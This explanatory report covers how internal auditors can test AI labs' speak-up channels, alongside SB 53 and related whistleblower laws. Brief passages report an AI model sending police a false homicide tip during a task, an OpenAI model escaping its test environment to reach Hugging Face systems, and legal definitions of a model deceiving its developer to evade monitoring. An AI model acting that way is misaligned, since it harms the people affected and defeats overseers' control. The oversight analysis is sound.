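# Auditing Internal Speak-Up Channels at AI Labs

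## What a speak-up channel is and why incident escalation needs one

A speak-up channel is any route a company provides for raising a concern outside the normal reporting line. It can be a telephone hotline, a web form, a compliance mailbox or a named officer, and many channels accept anonymous reports. Companies in many industries run one, including the developers of the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. At an AI developer, a concern may be about a model as well as a colleague. For example, testers may have overlooked a dangerous ability, or the company may have launched a model without a promised check.

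The same companies ordinarily handle safety problems through incident escalation, in which staff pass an incident up to people with authority to respond. Most bad news should go through that process. The speak-up channel is a backstop that ought to catch what escalation misses. It is awkward to audit because people mostly use it when something else has already gone wrong. Internal auditors, who check whether a company's controls work, have to find out whether a concern reached someone with the power to act, in time and with its substance intact.

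### Incidents and near misses

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions of an AI incident in use and found no agreement on whether an incident must have caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union's AI Act count only events that led to harm, such as an injury or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and only one of them does not require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

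A near miss is an event that could have done harm but didn't. Older safety-critical industries deliberately collect data on them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and that the Basel II banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the US transport safety board, whose reportable incidents include some malfunctions that hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

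That absence makes individual employees more important. A near miss leaves no victim and no outside complaint, and sometimes the only evidence is what one person happened to see. Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those were failures of running services, so the figure does not carry over directly to a close call inside a research lab, but it does suggest that automated detection leaves many problems for people to report.

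### The two routes

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab discovers that the software that logs a model's actions during internal tests recorded nothing for two weeks. Nothing bad seems to have happened, but nobody can be sure without those records.

On the ordinary route, she tells her manager, who tells the safety team. The team assesses the gap and, if it is serious enough, takes it to a senior committee that can halt the tests or hold back a release. That committee is the decision-maker, meaning the person or body with authority to change, delay or stop the activity the concern is about.

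In the second route, the same engineer bypasses her manager and writes to the compliance team or uses a hotline. Compliance enters the report in a case management system, the software and procedures that log, assign, track and close reports. Someone then triages the report, making a first decision about what kind it is, how urgent it is and who should handle it. If the concern proves valid, it goes to the same senior committee or directly to the board of directors.

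OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes both routes. The company prefers that staff raise safety concerns in the normal course of research, launches and policy discussions, because resolving them is a "high context endeavor". This is reasonable, since a compliance officer will rarely know what two weeks of missing records mean for a particular model, while the engineer's own colleagues may know at once. But staff who feel uncomfortable with the normal route, or who think an issue needs more attention, can at any time go to Compliance or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that Compliance manages. Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts and may take it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The stated aim is to establish whether the right people are making the decision and have enough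 information. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation.

Anthropic lists an emergency alerting system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, and a separate anonymous channel for potential violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments. The first is incident escalation and the second is a speak-up channel. Anthropic also lists an open forum for suggesting safety improvements, which is harder to classify.

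Proposals for outsiders include similar escalation steps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that independent evaluators working inside a developer first report significant concerns to a designated senior safety employee, then take serious or unresolved ones to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases go to a government.

On either route, a concern can reach a decision-maker only if the company has settled who that is, and the published documents are often vague about it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

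### How the ordinary route fails

The engineer's manager may soften the news or fail to pass it on, even in good faith. He may think that restarting the recorder solved the problem, and after two retellings "we cannot say what the model did for two weeks" may have become "logging issue, resolved". A speak-up channel can catch this because the engineer describes the problem in her own words to someone outside her reporting line. But it works only if she learns that her message stalled. If her manager told her that the safety team was looking into it, she has no reason to write to anyone else.

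Filtering can also happen between executives and the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) takes that year's crisis on OpenAI's board as a sign of how much damage can follow when directors and senior management have different information, though it concedes that too little was public at the time to tell what an audit function would have changed. A speak-up channel that ends with senior management cannot correct for what senior management leaves out when it informs the board.

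Escalation can also fail when a team decides how serious an event is. The safety team may hear the whole story and class it as minor in good faith, because the definitions are unsettled. Whether an instance of model deception showed a "materially" higher risk is a judgement, and under SB 53 that judgement can decide whether the company has to tell the state. A speak-up channel can get such a case reviewed again if someone disagrees strongly enough to use it. But the compliance staff who review it need technical advice, and in a small field the obvious adviser may belong to the team that made the first decision, in which case that team is reviewing its own work and reaches the same answer.

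A speak-up channel is most clearly useful when the person who would normally handle a concern is also its subject. An engineer, for example, should not have to report a research director's shortcut to that director. The channel helps as long as the director does not see the report, so the company has to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns the case. OpenAI describes such a check in its procedure for misconduct reports but not in its shorter procedure for AI safety concerns.

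Launch dates raise a different problem, because a concern may reach the decision-makers and still be overruled. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios, staff at the two companies accuse management of putting the race for the technology above safety. The account is secondhand and gives only one side. If it is even partly right, though, a hotline that ends at a committee of the same managers will deliver its reports to people with the same deadline. The channel can still put the concern in front of them before they decide, leave a record that they saw it, and offer a way to reach a board committee with less at stake in the launch date. OpenAI tells its staff that disagreement with a decision does not by itself mean something has gone wrong, and this is the right standard for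 an auditor too. If a committee understood the risk and accepted it, the channel worked, even though the committee may have chosen badly.

Speak-up channels can't surface incidents that nobody has noticed. On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the model, notified the police on October 7, 81 days later. A speak-up channel could have shortened that delay only if someone at the company already knew about the tip.

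Anthropic reported that in August 2026, while its staff were assembling transcripts to share with the outside evaluation group METR, they found a set that a previous review had missed. The set contained a security incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Automated scanning of this kind is needed to catch incidents that no one witnesses, and a speak-up channel can't replace it.

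But people can report the conditions that make such an event likely. After Anthropic disclosed three earlier security incidents, US Rep. Casar's office sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered. One was whether anyone, inside or outside the company, had warned it of the risk of such an incident. If someone inside had, an auditor would want to know where the warning went. If nobody had, either the risk went unnoticed or staff saw it and kept quiet.

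### Why a backstop is hard to audit

Internal audit reports to a company's board and tests whether the company's controls work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, describes this work in its *Statements of Position* as independent, objective assurance and advice. In the IIA's three lines model, as summarised in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), operational staff own and manage risk, specialist functions such as compliance monitor and challenge them, and internal audit, the third line, assesses the whole. Internal audit can examine a hotline that compliance runs because it does not take management decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks from AI labs and gave seven of them zero for internal audit involvement, although a company's practice may be better than its published documents.

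Speak-up channels are hard to audit partly because they are rarely used. An auditor who tests payment approvals can sample from thousands of transactions, but a lab's speak-up channel might receive only a handful of safety reports a year. Suppose it receives six, and each has a one in ten chance of being lost. The chance that all six get through is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so an auditor could read every file and find nothing wrong. Past cases alone can't show that the channel is reliable, so the auditor also has to test it directly.

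Confidentiality makes auditing a speak-up channel harder. OpenAI limits what a reporter provides to a small number of people who need to know it, and it has no access to the metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. These are good protections, but they make an auditor's work more difficult. Each additional reader of a file might work out who wrote it, and in a team of eight the subject of the report can be enough to identify the reporter. The auditor also can't meet an anonymous reporter to ask whether the file reflects what she meant.

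A channel may receive no reports because managers listen and the ordinary route works, or because people are afraid. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it examined suffered retaliation, meaning adverse treatment because they had raised a concern, and that fear of retaliation weighed against speaking up in over 40% of cases. The second figure probably understates how often fear matters, because all thirty cases involve people who did speak up. Others may stay silent because they don't know the channel exists. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, reports in *AI Companies* that many of the insiders it interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system. AIWI campaigns on this subject and its interviewees may not be typical, but a lab can easily ask its own staff the same question.

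Concerns that never enter the channel leave no file. An auditor who starts with the case management system and works through its log therefore checks only the reports that were not lost at the earliest stages.

### The steps a concern has to pass

If the engineer reports the two weeks of missing records to the speak-up channel, her concern has to pass through seven steps, and it can get lost by accident at any of them.

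| Step | What has to happen | How the concern can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Access | She knows the channel exists and can reach it safely, without giving her name if she prefers | She has never heard of it, or believes the company can trace her |
| Report | She gives enough detail for a stranger to act on | The form has categories for fraud and harassment and none for a model |
| Triage | Someone recognises a safety matter, judges its urgency and picks the right handler | It goes to human resources as a quarrel with her manager |
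| Investigation | People with technical knowledge and no stake in the answer establish the facts | The investigator relies on the team that called the gap minor |
| Arrival at a decision-maker | A person or committee that can stop the tests or the release receives the substance in time | A one-line summary reaches the committee after the launch |
| Reply to the reporter | She learns what the company concluded, as far as confidentiality allows | She hears nothing and assumes that nobody read it |
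| Protection afterwards | Nobody treats her worse for having reported | Months later her projects go to someone else |

When a report is lost at an early step, the records of later steps don't show the failure. If triage sends the engineer's report to human resources, the investigators will have a clean record because they never saw it. The last two steps also affect the first. Colleagues notice whether she got an answer and what happened to her work, and the next person who finds a gap in the records will decide whether to report it partly based on what they saw.

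## From the 2024 right-to-warn letter to the legal duties of today

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on a site called Right to Warn. They asked AI companies to give staff a safe way to raise concerns about risk, which no American law then required for AI. Seven signed by name and six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

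### The argument for a right to warn

The signatories argued that AI companies know things outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work, and how likely various harms are. The companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments, and no obligation to share it with civil society. That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which might itself be failing to act on them.

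The signatories argued that whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who thought a new model would help amateurs make a pathogen might have had no offence to report, since no statute forbade releasing the model.

The 2024 letter was mostly right about the law. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, explains that California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report violations of law but not those who report a danger that breaks no rule. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, add that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only by government employees. New York was an exception. The New York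 Legislature's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025) also protects private-sector employees who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses such a danger.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies would neither forbid criticism over risk nor punish it by withholding vested economic benefits, such as shares a person has already earned. They would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would also let staff raise concerns publicly, provided that staff protect trade secrets. Finally, they would not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

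A verifiably anonymous process would protect reporters more than an ordinary confidential hotline, where someone knows the reporter's name and promises to keep it secret. Nobody at the company would learn the name, and "verifiably" suggests that staff could check this themselves or rely on an outsider who has checked it, rather than take the company's word. The signatories did not specify how. An outside security firm could examine the software, for example, or an organisation that the company doesn't control could receive the reports. If the engineer with the two weeks of missing records can reach the web form only through her work account, she has to trust the company not to identify her.

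The list of recipients also matters, because staff who could reach a board, a regulator and an independent body of experts would not depend on any one of them. A board can halt a release, but it also answers for the company's commercial success. A regulator has no commercial stake, but in 2024 it might have had no power over a risk that no law addressed. The experts could judge the technical question but could not stop anything.

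In return, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should try it before going public. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to tell the public. So a company that prefers to settle these disputes internally has good reason to check whether its channel works.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025, just under 16 months after the letter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, separate from its duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

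Section 1107 of the Labor Code lets covered employees report, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its four kinds of incident are nearly the same as those a developer must report to the state, but slightly broader. Under Section 1107, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts if it causes a loss of property, even if nobody is hurt.

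A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form. Under Section 1107.2, a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage.

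Some of the duties in Section 1107.1 apply to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company may not prevent covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It also may not retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the transparency part of SB 53.

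Every frontier developer must also give covered employees clear notice of these rights. It can either send a written notice each year and collect acknowledgements, or post notices in every workplace and separately inform new and remote staff.

Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously when they believe in good faith that they have information about such a danger or violation. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

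The engineer's job probably makes her a covered employee, but it would be hard to present two weeks of missing records as a danger to more than 50 people. However, a large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so if the framework commits the company to logging what models do in internal tests, the gap may itself violate SB 53. She could report it on that ground without showing that kind of danger. The Institute for Law & AI notes that section 1102.5 protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a violation of SB 53. A reporting form that mentions only catastrophic danger would discourage the reports that staff can most easily justify.

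An auditor can turn the clauses into questions with yes or no answers.

| Clause of the Labor Code | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Covered employees, 1107(b) | Does the company have a written list of the roles it treats as covered? |
| Catastrophic risk, 1107(a) | Does the channel accept a report from someone who cannot put a number on the possible harm? |
| Freedom to disclose, 1107.1(a) and (b) | Are all contracts and policies free of terms that would stop a covered employee from going to the authorities? |
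| Notice, 1107.1(d) | Does every covered employee have a current notice by one of the two permitted methods? |
| Anonymous process, 1107.1(e)(1) | Can a covered employee report without revealing who she is? |
| Permitted subjects, 1107.1(e)(1) | Does the form invite reports of suspected violations of SB 53 as well as dangers? |
| Monthly update, 1107.1(e)(1) | Did the company make an update available to every reporter in each month that the case was open? |
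| Content of the update, 1107.1(e)(1) | Did each update cover both the investigation and the action taken? |
| Quarterly sharing, 1107.1(e)(2)(A) | Did officers and directors receive the disclosures and responses in each of the last four quarters? |
| Accused officer or director, 1107.1(e)(2)(B) | Did the company withhold each such report from the person it accused? |

A company can give an anonymous reporter the required monthly updates only if messages travel both ways, for instance through a mailbox that she opens with a case number. The quarterly sharing clause refers to "disclosures and responses", so sharing only the number of reports would not be enough, but the Legislature did not specify whether a summary would be. A company can also keep to the quarterly schedule and still share a report only after the launch it concerned.

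The question about an accused director goes beyond what the clause requires. California lifts the duty to share the report with that director but does not forbid sharing it. An auditor should still ask, because the reporter is at risk if the accused director sees the report.

### Where the statute leaves room for argument

The largest uncertainty is who is covered. The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad reading, which covers almost anyone with some responsibility for information security, and a narrow one, which covers only the safety team or the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. It thinks the definition likely covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, considers the definition far too narrow and objects that it depends on dramatic occurrences.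 Her list of those occurrences omits the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, which requires no actual harm.

A company can avoid most of this argument by opening its channel to all staff. That would also protect covered employees because, as the Institute warns, a smaller pool of users makes it easier to work out who wrote a report. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the writer.

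SB 53 does not protect contractors, and both the Institute and Luskin criticise this. AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so the first person to see a problem may not be covered. The Institute thinks a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period could argue in court that she is really an employee. The law does not protect outside evaluation firms either.

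SB 53 also lets employees use the internal channel if they report in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Suppose a tester misreads an evaluation score and sincerely concludes that a model can design a nerve agent. The law entitles her to use the channel, but if her name leaks and the company dismisses her, she may have no claim under section 1107.1, because a court could find that her belief had no reasonable basis. The Institute considers reasonable cause a generally whistleblower-friendly standard, and most careful reporters would probably meet it. But a nervous employee can't know in advance how a court will judge her evidence. A company can remove this problem by promising in its policy to protect every good-faith report.

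The harm threshold makes that uncertainty worse. The Institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths spread over separate events, or a huge cyberattack that a person directed. Whistleblowers need only reasonable cause to believe there is a foreseeable and material risk, so Luskin overstates the burden in writing that they would have to show one. Still, even a careful engineer can seldom tell whether a flaw might injure 40 people or 60.

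An OpenAI model recently broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. An autonomous cyberattack is a type of event that SB 53 covers, but the employee would also have needed reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, unless she could show that the weak test environment violated the company's own framework.

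Staff may also lack legal protection when they report to the people who run the channel. Section 1107.1(a) protects a disclosure to another covered employee with authority to investigate, but a compliance officer who reads hotline reports, or an outside firm that operates the hotline, may not be a covered employee. The Institute reads the law as clearly protecting those who qualify to use the channel, and a court might well agree. A company can settle the question by giving whoever receives reports formal responsibility for addressing critical safety incidents.

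The Legislature did not define a "reasonable" process. The Institute worries that staff would hesitate to use a channel that belongs to in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. SB 53 also does not specify a confidentiality policy for the channel.

According to the Institute, the state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower protections. That maximum is 0.002% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. SB 53 also has a penalty of up to $1 million for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own safety framework, but the list doesn't include the duty to run a channel. The larger penalty might still apply indirectly. The framework has to describe internal governance practices, and a company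 that includes its channel there and then neglects it would be breaching its framework.

A lawsuit is the stronger deterrent. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her mistreatment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case runs, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can award lawyers' fees. Luskin objects that the law does not list back pay or compensatory and punitive damages. The Institute expects a successful employee to be entitled to damages, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, so the doubt is about how much she could recover.

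### Which companies have to run a channel

California does not require these companies to register, so no official list exists. On January 26, 2026, the Institute counted OpenAI as the only large frontier developer, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers of any size. That count is now out of date. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named Anthropic and OpenAI as companies subject to a new Illinois law with the same thresholds. The Illinois Senate Democrats said the law targets the developers of models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Neither statement is a legal finding, but OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies a reader can name with the most confidence.

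Others may well qualify. Google and Meta earn far more than $500 million, so their status depends only on whether they have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and companies rarely publish their training totals. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so xAI could qualify as part of a larger group. A company that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still give notice and refrain from retaliation, but it doesn't need a channel.

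An internal auditor can use the company's own records to check whether it meets the revenue and computing thresholds, and should do so every January because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company can cross the computing threshold by improving a model it already has.

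New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements starting January 1, 2027. Both states must publish the names of the developers that have filed.

### What California's Attorney General must report

From January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports the office has reviewed. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to publish it, although documents sent to a legislature often become public. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or a reporter's confidentiality. The employees' reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

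The figures will cover only reports that reached the Attorney General, not concerns raised only through a company's internal channel. Because the law covers so few companies, even aggregate figures could identify one of them, so the published report may contain little detail. An auditor could still learn something if several people went to the state in a year when her own company's channel received no reports, but she could not tell whether any of them worked at her company.

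### What the signatories have not yet got

SB 53 establishes part of the anonymous process the letter called for. Large developers must provide one, and their directors see the reports. But the law does not require anyone to verify the anonymity, and reports go only to the company. Employees who want to report to the state must use a separate route, and the Institute notes that the law guarantees neither anonymity nor confidentiality there. The law gives no role to an independent expert body. The signatories also wanted former employees included, but it is unclear whether the law covers them, because its definition refers to an employee's current responsibilities.

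The other demands are largely unmet. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered staff from going to the authorities, but not contracts that bar public criticism. Withholding someone's shares because she made a protected report could count as retaliation, but no clause mentions equity. The law also does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The signatories had agreed to start with an anonymous process only if it reached the board, regulators and an independent organisation. California's process does not reach all three, so by the signatories' terms staff should still be free to go public. Some companies offer more than the law requires.

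### Other states

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Anonymous internal channel | Updates owed to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Required of large frontier developers | Monthly |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Retaliation rules in force since October 1, 2026 | Required of large frontier developers by January 1, 2027 | "Reasonable" |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Whistleblower rules begin January 1, 2027 | Required of large frontier developers | Monthly |
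| New York, RAISE Act | Begins January 1, 2027 | Not required | None |

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Its requirements for an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors are almost identical to California's, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) recognises, although another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes them as going beyond California. The Illinois act is weaker in that it creates no private right to sue and lacks California's rules on the burden of proof and lawyers' fees, though Illinois's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

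From 2028, SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in the US. The auditor must test compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which does not contain the whistleblower rules. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and could examine the speak-up channel as part of that work, but is not required to. For now, the company's internal audit function may be the only one that tests the channel.

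The Illinois law appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests if they come under Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 is a general clause about cumulative duties. Until somebody corrects this, staff who write to the state have less certainty about confidentiality than legislators probably intended.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) differs from California's law in several details. It forbids a company to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, whereas California's law only removes the duty to share the report with them. Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model that evades control, and a company's channel must accept reports of danger but need not accept reports of legal violations. The penalty is only $1,000 per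 violation, but it applies directly to a company that fails to set up a channel.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the resulting duties, none of which concerns whistleblowing. Earlier drafts included whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

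Staff in New York still have the state's general whistleblower statute, which in some ways is better than SB 53. It has no 50-casualty threshold, and Justia's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022) shows that it covers former employees and independent contractors. But an employee is usually protected for going to a public body only if she first made a good-faith effort to notify her employer. Her entry in the company's case management system could later be evidence that she did, so the auditor should check that the system records when each report arrived and that nobody can alter the date.

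### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive applies to most industries through national laws. Private employers with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Each member state decides whether employers must accept anonymous reports. A lab with staff in both California and Europe could meet both timetables by acknowledging every report within a week and then sending monthly updates.

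The directive protects contractors, former staff, and relatives who might suffer because of a report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 leaves out family members, which matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. The directive also protects some public disclosures, which is close to what the right-to-warn signatories wanted. For example, it covers disclosures made when earlier reports have produced no appropriate action or when the public faces imminent danger.

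But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so it once had the limitation that the signatories complained about. From August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to infringements of that Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to public health, safety and the like. A developer that neglects such a risk may therefore be breaking the law, and staff can report it on that basis.

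Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI concerns "healthy risk culture". The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The measure's examples of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they know the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns, and evidence that people use the channels and the company acts on their reports. It also mentions telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. These are indicators rather than strict duties, but they give auditors a standard for whether staff trust and use the channel, which the American statutes lack.

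### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it had not become law as of August 2026. It would protect people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring them to show that anyone broke the law. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the federal proposals, partly because it does not require the danger to be catastrophic. The bill would also bar companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits.

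In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed amending the annual defence bill to include nearly the same text. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment would extend coverage to contractors, but Luskin describes the 2025 bill as already covering them. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections.

Some older federal rules help when a safety concern also involves a crime or a misleading statement to investors. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), guidance from the law firm Debevoise, describes a Securities and Exchange Commission rule against using confidentiality agreements or other means to impede people who want to report securities violations. The firm adds that the Commission has recently enforced the rule less. Under a Justice Department programme, a company that reports its own misconduct within 120 days of an internal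 complaint can be eligible for a presumption that prosecutors will not bring charges. The company could lose that chance if the complaint spends four months in the wrong queue.

Federal law could also remove the state duties, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed every such move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July, Wilson Sonsini reported that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law. The Grassley bill would protect people who report but, as its supporters describe it, would not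 require companies to run a channel. If Congress passed it together with an override that covered the state whistleblower rules, staff would gain stronger protection but could lose their right to monthly updates and to have their reports reach the board.

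## The channels AI labs have built

SB 53 requires a "reasonable internal process" but lets companies design it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Of these, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published the policy behind their channel, and Anthropic has published only part of its policy. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and no other company appears to have published a full policy since.

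### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, two months before the right-to-warn letter. The line takes spoken and written reports at any hour. Compliance can use it to ask anonymous reporters questions or invite them to a meeting, and they are free to refuse.

OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct is a breach of law or company policy, or a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's models, products or services could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI handles the two differently at almost every step.

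| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to start | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Normal work discussions, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as an aim | No deadline |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Before Compliance assigns the case | Not mentioned |
| Who handles it | An investigation team | Compliance, with subject experts |
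| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice that the review has ended |
| Possible board committee | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| Contact afterwards | After 30 to 45 days, for some types of case | Not mentioned |

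OpenAI's decision not to treat a safety review as a formal investigation is defensible. Many safety concerns are disagreements about judgement, and a researcher who set a lenient test threshold shouldn't face an investigator for it. A review can also be faster than an investigation. But this approach causes problems when people dispute the facts, because Compliance can't tell whether a committee had enough information until someone establishes what information it had.

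The engineer with two weeks of missing records could end up on either track, and she may not know why they are missing. OpenAI lists weak monitoring as an example of a safety concern, so a recorder that failed by accident belongs on that track. If a colleague switched it off on purpose, that could be an intentional violation of an AI safety policy, which counts as misconduct.

The tracks also overlap on legal violations. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for severe risks, as a safety concern. But it designates a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the framework that SB 53 requires. Violating that one may break the law, and violations of AI safety law count as misconduct. If an employee reports that the company ignored both documents, the same event fits both tracks, and whoever triages her report decides whether she gets an investigation.

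After a safety review, Compliance may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter. If it passes the concern on, it can go to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI gives no criteria for choosing among them, and the reporter has no right to pick one. The choice matters because OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute urges the company to remove, so a concern sent to the group may not reach the person who makes the final decision.

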